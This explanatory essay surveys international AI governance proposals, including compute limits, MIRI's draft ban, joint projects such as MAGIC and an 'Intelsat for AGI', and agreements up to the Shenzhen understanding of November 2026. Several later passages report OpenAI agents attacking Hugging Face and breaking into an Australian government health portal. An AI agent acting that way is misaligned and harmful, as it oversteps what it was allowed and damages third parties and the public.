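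The agreement would deter violations through what Larsen and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI data centres if the deal broke down. This is the most direct attempt to make an agreement enforceable against a great power. It requires no Security Council vote, and it enforces the agreement through the vulnerability of data centres, which is also a reason for governments to refuse inspection.

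In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued that something like this already existed. They predicted that a government would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival dominate the world. But it is hard to deter a government from exceeding a limit that neither side can identify. Under Plan A, both governments would have agreed on limits beforehand and could follow the research.

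A threat against data centres is easier to believe than a threat against cities, because carrying it out need not kill many people, but it is also less frightening. The United States has about five times as much computing power in large AI clusters as China, so it would lose far more in an exchange of attacks that destroyed both countries' clusters. China might be tempted to start such an exchange if it fell far behind. Copies of finished models would survive, and whoever had hidden chips could go on using them.

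Inspectors could also misjudge why chips are missing. A shortfall of 200 might mean smuggling, bad records or the start of a secret project, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres over the wrong explanation could start a war. Smaller penalties, such as shutting down as many of the violator's chips as are missing, would give governments other options to try first.

Larsen and colleagues present Plan A as a recommendation, not as their best guess about the future. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI proposals fall apart once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. This exercise is useful, and few other proposals have gone through it. But they also decided how the American and Chinese governments in the story would react, so the story tests whether the plan is coherent, not whether real governments would sign it.

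### Forbidding superintelligence

The strictest detailed proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main provisions are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors monitor runs above 10²².
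- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must register them and keep them in a monitored facility.
- Research that would bring superintelligence closer, or make the agreement harder to verify, is illegal.
- Members may act against a country that continues anyway, whether or not it has signed, and may use force as a last resort.

The limit of 16 chips is far below the hundreds of thousands that some data centres hold, because an owner below it could still do a good deal of ordinary work but could not train a forbidden model in a useful time. At the speed used earlier, 16 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

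The ban on research into more efficient training methods is meant to keep compute thresholds from going out of date. If nobody finds such methods, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will still take 10²⁶ in ten years. The Atomic Development Authority would have had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives for a related reason.

Enforcing that ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips. A new training method may begin as a page of mathematics, and the people best able to discover one are spread across universities and companies all over the world. Inspectors would need to know what those people were working on, and would probably have to interview them and protect informers. Lilienthal's board objected to tracking scientists in 1946, when there were far fewer of them.

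An agency with these powers could also abuse them. Companies, hospitals and banks increasingly depend on AI chips, so a body that could shut the chips down would have influence far beyond AI safety. The two leading members might apply the rules more strictly to India or France than to themselves. MIRI's draft would give them the leading role because no ban could work without them, but that doesn't make the arrangement fair to other countries.

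Governments could limit the risk of an international AI agency abusing its power by having one body write the rules, another carry out inspections, and a court hear appeals. ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed a separate international tribunal in *A Narrow Path*, its 2024 plan for twenty years without superintelligence. Governments could also forbid inspectors to read customers' data, and make the agency's powers expire unless members renewed them. The IAEA has not become tyrannical, but it has also never had the power to stop a country from developing nuclear weapons.

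ControlAI is campaigning for a prohibition in 2026. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is considerable support for a small organisation, but it is for regulation by one country, which has neither the largest data centres nor the leading chip factories. MIRI's researchers admitted in their draft that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

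A ban would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. Under MIRI's proposal, people could go on using existing models, but new ones would have to be small, because the limit on training compute is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Slower progress in medicine would probably be the most serious loss, since about 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population.

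If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, about 7 per cent of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 7 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if AI medicine prevented fewer deaths, or if the calculation included the people who would never be born after an extinction. On this basis, a ten-year ban could never be justified if the total risk is estimated at 1 per cent, but with an estimate of 20 per cent it could be if the delay removed a little over a third of the risk.

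## Proposals to build advanced AI in a joint international project

Some people who favour a ban on private superintelligence would make one exception. They would let governments build advanced AI together, slowly and under guard, so that the world could still have its benefits. They often call this a "CERN for AI", but people use that name for at least three different things:

- A shared research laboratory would give scientists computing power and AI models that they could not afford alone.
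- A shared safety laboratory would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, while companies went on building it.
- An exclusive project would build the most advanced systems itself, and nobody else would be allowed to.

Only the exclusive project rests on the same reasoning as the Atomic Development Authority. Lilienthal's board wanted a government to be in breach as soon as it opened a uranium mine, whatever its explanation. A large training run outside an exclusive AI project would likewise be a breach. CERN's name fits such a project poorly, because CERN never stopped anyone from building an accelerator.

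### Laboratories without a monopoly

Ho and colleagues described versions of both laboratories in 2023. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI systems for countries that private companies serve badly, perhaps because their models handle the local languages poorly. Member states and development programmes would pay, and existing AI companies would supply much of the technology. The Collaborative would work in a similar way to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries.

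Ho and colleagues cite the Atomic Development Authority as one precedent for the Collaborative, which might also hold a powerful technology on behalf of many countries. But the Collaborative would have no monopoly, and would struggle to share a general-purpose model's useful abilities without sharing the dangerous ones. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting the movement of its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The Collaborative might also exclude governments likely to use AI for war, or admit only those that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues leave its voting rules open, and doubt that access to AI would help poor countries much without better education and infrastructure.

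The proposed AI Safety Project would be closer to CERN. The American and British governments would probably start it with AI companies and independent researchers, and membership would widen later. Its researchers would get large computers, engineers and access to the companies' models. They would publish their safety findings, while members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

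The companies might refuse access to their models, since a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to build one. Researchers can run many tests by sending a model questions, but they need its weights to study its internal workings. Ho and colleagues think older models would often be enough for this work. They also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and suggest joint appointments as a remedy.

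The best-funded public plan to use the CERN name is for a modest research laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes the resulting Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a network of existing centres across Europe. The Commission launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, according to its *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* puts the pilot's budget at €107 million, with another €600 million to give scientists access to very large data centres. ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) reported that RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026,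 when the Commission was recruiting scientists for an advisory board.

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind *Raise the bar submission*, had wanted an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe. RAISE's €107 million would cover little of the cost. In 2024 Belfield put the cost of training one leading model at $10 million to $100 million, and the cost of the computers at about ten times as much. RAISE may well help a biologist in Copenhagen, but it will do nothing to end the AI race. Its aim, a Commission official told a conference, was to outpace the United States and China.

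### Three designs for an exclusive project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the purest version of a joint project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all paid work. MAGIC's members would forbid all training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium, the same limit MIRI's researchers later chose. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs, and would stop exporting AI chips to countries that stayed out. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would remain legal.

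MAGIC's researchers would begin by trying to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody has yet proved a model of that size safe, so the consortium might never get past the first step, and the proposal would then amount to a ban on more capable models.

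Since 2023, developers have released open-weight models much more capable than GPT-4, so people outside MAGIC already have stronger systems than the ones it would start with.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", in which governments and companies would buy shares. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to develop the AGI. Members would need its permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

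Belfield models his proposed AI partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contributed different amounts and got different degrees of access. The partnership would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one model. Its members would then decide, one generation at a time, whether to pay for a larger model. Belfield would not ban private developers from competing, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it, until rivals had little choice but to join or build smaller models.

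| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that accepts the ban, perhaps led by the US and China | Nine founders; others, including China, may buy shares | The US, democratic allies including Taiwan, and Western companies |
| Money | Left open | Governments and companies buy shares | Governments and companies split the cost |
| Votes | Left open | By shareholding, with 52% for the US | The US decides after consulting the others |
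| Trained models | In a guarded site with no internet connection | Encrypted, with each founder holding a part | In American data centres under American security |
| Benefits | Members share discoveries, and later profits | Profits by shareholding, plus shares and cheap access for co-operative outsiders | Members get access, the US first |
| Outsiders | No AI chips | No AI-related trade unless they give up large training runs | No newest chips, but some safety information |

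*Taking control* (2023), which includes MAGIC in a longer list of policies, promises "democratic oversight" of the most dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would vote on what, or who would pay. They also set aside whether governments would agree to a ban.

### Who could block a decision

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, those that have given up unauthorised large training runs and have not attacked members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

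Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model and what limits to put on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes. How much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on who buys the 23 per cent. In the table, only government-held shares count towards the total, and the shares reserved for countries in good standing carry votes.

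| Who has bought the 23 points on sale | Points with votes | US share of the votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies only, or nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |

If countries buy all the shares on sale, the other founders' 15 points are just enough to give the United States a two-thirds majority. The other founders cannot block a decision alone, because the United States could seek votes from the countries that bought shares. If companies buy 22 points or more, the United States has a two-thirds majority by itself and no one can block its decisions. It would also have that majority on the first day, before anyone had bought a share.

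Forethought's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Any four, such as the four chip countries, could therefore block one. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this condition. Without it, the allies could pay for 15 per cent of the project and have no say over what the AI was trained to do. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's, however many that member had.

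Poorer countries would have even less influence. Half of the reserved 10 per cent of shares would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so India would receive about 0.9 per cent of all shares if every country were in good standing. These shares would not give India a seat on the board, because they would be a gift and a seat requires contributing more than 1 per cent of the investment.

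Belfield is more direct about American control. He expects the allies to have a voice and the right to leave, but no votes. The F-35 programme suggests that these rights may do little to protect an ally in a dispute with the United States. Turkey joined in 2002 and made parts for the aircraft, but the United States expelled it in 2019 after it bought Russian air-defence missiles.

### Why the United States might share

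Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States could have built its satellite network alone. Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat, easily raised $200 million from investors. The US government wanted partners mainly to gain prestige in the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. It reached an agreement in only two years, partly because it negotiated with a small group and left the permanent terms until later.

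The allies have more to bargain with this time. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential parts. The allies could refuse to sell to a purely American project, or they could fund their own. But Belfield questions how credible this threat is, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China. The threat would also weaken once American companies had enough chips, so the allies have a reason to negotiate early.

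### Faster or slower

The main argument for a single project is that it could slow down when the work became dangerous. A company that pauses for six months to test a system may lose customers to a competitor, but a project with no close competitor could take that time. It could also assign safety researchers who now work for rival companies to the same problem.

Forethought's project would get that freedom by first speeding up development. It would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to put itself clearly ahead. Belfield cites a projection for 2030 that implies the largest runs will grow about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a run three times larger would come about ten months early, and one ten times larger about 21 months early. Forethought accepts this acceleration because it values control over the final stage more than a later start.

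That trade is good only if the governments stop when they need to. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and members who had paid for it would want a return. MAGIC avoids this risk by starting small and requiring proof of safety before each step, but its members would have to fund it for years without getting a more capable system.

A joint project could also suffer unintended delays. Belfield admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. An AI project with the same faults could lose its lead before making use of it.

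### Keeping the models secure

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret, since the project employed some 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from 1942. But Soviet spies infiltrated it, and one of the most valuable, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, came to Los Alamos with the British team. Working with allies can therefore let enemy spies in, though Americans spied for the Soviet Union too.

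Companies would need much stricter security to keep out a hostile government. Belfield writes that staff could face measures such as checks on their finances and private lives, a need for permission to travel, and work in cramped rooms without windows or personal phones. He expects this to slow research and deter people from joining. MAGIC would also bar its scientists from similar work after they left. It would vet safety discoveries before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, because a method that gets more ability out of a small model could make a large one more dangerous.

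A single project would leave fewer sites to guard, but it would still have to let people use its models. Belfield proposes that the project either run them centrally or send copies to licensed companies in member countries, which he compares to an enrichment plant supplying fuel to power stations. The comparison doesn't hold for theft, because a thief could copy a stolen model, unlike stolen fuel.

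Forethought also wants to guard against theft by the host. It would encrypt the weights so that at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them. This protects a stored copy quite well. But ordinary chips need unlocked weights to run a model, so a government that controlled the building could try to copy them while the model was in use. Special hardware can make this harder, though a government that held the machines would have time to look for a way around it.

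### Power in one place

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It argues that governments would then be better than companies, because company boards are not designed to exercise political power. But a consortium of governments would be harder for others to resist than one country, since it could control the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer adversaries.

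Belfield responds to the general worry about concentration by arguing that only four or five companies can afford to compete anyway. Going from four companies to one project would still be a large change, because four companies can expose one another's mistakes, try different methods and give unhappy employees or customers somewhere else to go.

Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to restrain itself, because each member would fear domination by the others. Forethought's proposal would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and would put half of the computing power outside the United States. It would also forbid training the AI to be loyal to any one country or person.

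These restraints are weakest against the United States, the member they are mainly meant to restrain. American forces could seize the half on American soil, and might disconnect the switches first. The planners of 1946 hoped for at least a year's warning after a government seized an atomic plant, but a government that seized a working AI system could use it the same day. If one leader could use the switches alone, he could also threaten to cut off everyone's AI in an ordinary trade dispute.

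### Rivals outside the project

A project without China would end the race among Western companies but not the race between countries. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the danger of espionage. He argues that China would fear an allied project less than an American one, because a surprise attack is harder to plan in secret when several governments and companies are involved. The allied project could also show China some of its safety tests and allow inspections.

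This would help if China mainly feared a surprise attack. But the partnership would also deny China the best chips and aim for a clear lead in a technology that both sides might think decisive. If the Chinese government did think it decisive, it would have more reason to race, steal the models or sabotage the data centres. A larger lead would give the project more time for safety work, but would also make it look more alarming from outside.

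Forethought offers China better terms. China could give up large training runs in return for cheap access to AI, a few shares and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. It could also join as a shareholder. If it bought all the shares on sale, 23 per cent of the total, and won the support of every country that held reserved shares, it would have 33 per cent of the votes behind it, a third of a percentage point less than it would need to block a decision that the founders supported. China would then own more of the project than Britain, Japan, Germany and the other five smaller founders combined, but it would still need the vote of at least one of them to stop the United States from releasing a system that China thought dangerous.

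## What governments have agreed on AI

No government has joined a project like these or accepted an international limit on the AI systems its companies may build. Since 2023, governments have agreed on much weaker steps. The table sorts these steps by the forms of control in the French proposals of 1932, which ranged from a promise that nobody checks to an international armed force. Most of the AI agreements are weaker than even such a promise.

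| Step | Who took part | What they accepted | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A shared description of the risks | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Not to build or release models too risky by their own standards | Promise on trust |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The US, Britain, the EU and others signed | Laws to protect human rights when governments use AI | Promise, with reports to other members |
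| Network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests of AI models | Inspection, if the developer agrees |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | Principles | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | Scientific reports and a yearly discussion | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary principles, mostly on access to AI | None |
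| US–China agreement, September 2026 | The US and China | Talks, and warnings about accidents | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | The US and China | Human involvement in military decisions | Promise on trust |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's main achievement was to get the United States and China to sign the same warning that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, the leading companies and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

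At Seoul six months later, companies made the most specific promise. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. One Chinese company, Zhipu, joined. The promise was weaker than a prohibition because each company set its own limit and could change it later, and governments gained no power to punish a company that broke it.

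The network of national institutes comes closest to inspection. Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes after Bletchley, and the network's members now run the same tests on a model and compare their results. This is useful because two teams testing the same system can get quite different answers. But the British and American institutes test unreleased models only when developers hand them over, and China does not belong to the network.

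At the Paris AI summit in 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, saying the text had too little practical detail on global governance. The United States did sign the statement from the New Delhi summit a year later, where India had made wider access to AI the main subject, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

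The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the only treaty in the table. Its members designed the treaty mainly to protect people from misuse of AI by public authorities. It exempts national defence, lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, and sets no limit on how powerful an AI system may be.

### A panel that advises and a Dialogue that discusses

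The United Nations began with an advisory body of 39 experts, which published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The experts looked at seven international AI initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, most of them developing, belonged to none. They considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce but decided against recommending one at that stage, suggesting that governments might need it if the risks became more serious.

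The General Assembly adopted two of their milder suggestions without a vote in August 2025. One was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year the panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means it cannot tell governments what to do about the dangers it describes.

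The other was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion, but the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The panel also has no right to see a company's models or records, so it depends largely on what developers choose to publish. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Despite the panel's limits, the United States voted against them, along with Paraguay, and the American delegate said that the UN was exceeding its authority.

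On 21 September 2026, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre wrote it as head of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI.

### A week in New York

That warning opened the General Assembly's busiest week on AI so far. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address on 22 September. President Trump told the same audience that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

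On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei wanted common standards for testing models and agreements narrow enough for every country to accept, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments could probably agree on such a ban quickly, because nearly all have already renounced these weapons. But the existing treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and a ban on using AI to make them would need inspectors just as much.

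Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, also wanted stricter rules on disclosing incidents, but he thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He defended open models, which several of the stricter proposals would restrict, and pointed out that his company had used AI to protect itself.

The Security Council is the only existing body that could in principle impose a limit on AI, because it can give orders that bind every country, but the United States has a veto. Kratsios told the meeting that governments should build their own expertise and institutions and cooperate internationally to share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

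### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two days later Washington reached a separate agreement with Beijing. Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks that month, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called these exchanges the two countries' first AI dialogue. They were the first under Trump, but American and Chinese officials had held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024.

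The agreement is three sentences long. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's version is nearly identical, except that it uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Americans said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

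Neither text defines an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, on what the channel would need, and his answer amounts to a sequence:

1. Each government requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. Technical staff on each side send, receive and assess the warnings.

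The first step is probably the hardest. In July, OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its agents were the likely attackers, according to its report. If the target had been a Chinese power company, American officials could not have explained the attack during that week, because they would not have known who was responsible. The channel would work better for an accident that a company notices at once. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

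### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The leaders discussed AI, so the exchange promised for November took place at least in that sense. News reports of the trip mention no separate session of the new dialogue and no terms for the incident channel.

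The main result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes both phrases, which differ in scope. The American navy's Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for a sailor. The first phrase might forbid this, while the second would probably allow it.

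The understanding is also hard to pin down because no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official news agency reported a more general statement by Xi, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on human control only of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that in writing. The new promise is broader but easier to deny, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

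Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Even so, his tone had changed since September. He said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and the two were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

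### Why Washington refuses a global regulator

Trump's statements of September and November are less contradictory than they sound, because he objects to a world body much more than to a deal with Xi. He objects partly on economic grounds. He told the General Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and said in November that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also thinks that the country that wins in AI "wins", and that the United States is well ahead.

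Bessent adds a military reason, arguing that hostile AI is coming whatever the United States does and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An agreement to slow down would weaken that defence if China ignored it, and nobody can yet check reliably whether China is obeying a limit on training. American voters and courts can also correct an American regulator, but they would have little power over an international one in which China had a vote. A more cautious president might well share some of these serious concerns.

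Bessent exaggerated when he said that any AI attack now comes from Chinese models, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face used OpenAI's models. A lead over China does not protect against accidents at home, and a larger lead may come from taking more risks.

People who want international limits begin their case with such accidents. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, yet Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested or contained its agents. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone". Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves. National rules can't fully address Australia's lack of say, since the countries with the leading developers would decide how much risk everyone else should bear.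 A duty to report accidents and pay for the damage would help, and none of this means that every country needs a vote on every model.

### China, Europe and the developing countries

China speaks much more warmly of international governance. Fu Cong, its UN ambassador, asked the Security Council for stronger regulation, emergency procedures and cross-border cooperation. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. According to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in The Standard, China launched the organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members, and it soon had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia.

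The organisation promotes access to AI and a larger role for developing countries in governing it. Li's proposal did not include foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories or limits on what those laboratories could train. Even if the organisation never regulated anything, China would gain from it, because members that adopt Chinese models and standards become customers and allies.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals and reduce dependence on China. It had grown to 26 countries by November 2026. The group includes Japan, South Korea and others that could make a chip agreement work, but it asks nothing of them on AI safety. Its declarations aren't binding, and some members also cooperate with countries outside the group. Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety only days after signing the latest declaration, and Kazakhstan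 belongs to both groups.

European governments have done more to regulate AI within Europe than internationally. The EU's AI law applies to any company that sells in the EU market, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. European leaders' international proposals are less specific. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, used a speech at the Security Council to call for an international framework to regulate AI. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a scientific body like the one that assesses climate change, and the UN panel is roughly what she proposed. Neither proposal included an agency that could stop a training run.

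Developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in how it is governed. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, stated that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance and that poorer countries should share in the technology. More than 140 countries had co-sponsored a similar Chinese resolution a year earlier. A cap on the largest training runs would have little effect on most of them now, since they have no developers near the limit. But it could keep them dependent on countries that already have advanced models, much as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divided its members into those with nuclear weapons and those without.

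### Inspectors, companies and ownership

No agreement between governments gives foreign inspectors a right to enter an AI laboratory or data centre, or requires declarations like those under the nuclear treaty. The United States and China have not agreed to tell each other how many chips they have. Compliance with the Shenzhen understanding would be especially hard to check, because the proof of human involvement lies inside military command systems that neither country would show the other.

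The European Union is the only place where states have pooled authority over private AI developers. The European Commission can demand documents from a company, test its model, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and have the model withdrawn from the European market. The 27 member states, none of which is home to the leading developers, have transferred sovereignty to the Commission by giving it these powers. But its authority is limited to the European market. It cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or forbid a company to train a model there, and a company that found the rules too strict could stop selling in Europe.

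Governments have not discussed any transfer of ownership in these talks. Lilienthal's board wanted to spread atomic plants around the world, but Trump has said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. He said this at the press conference where he announced joint guardrails with China.
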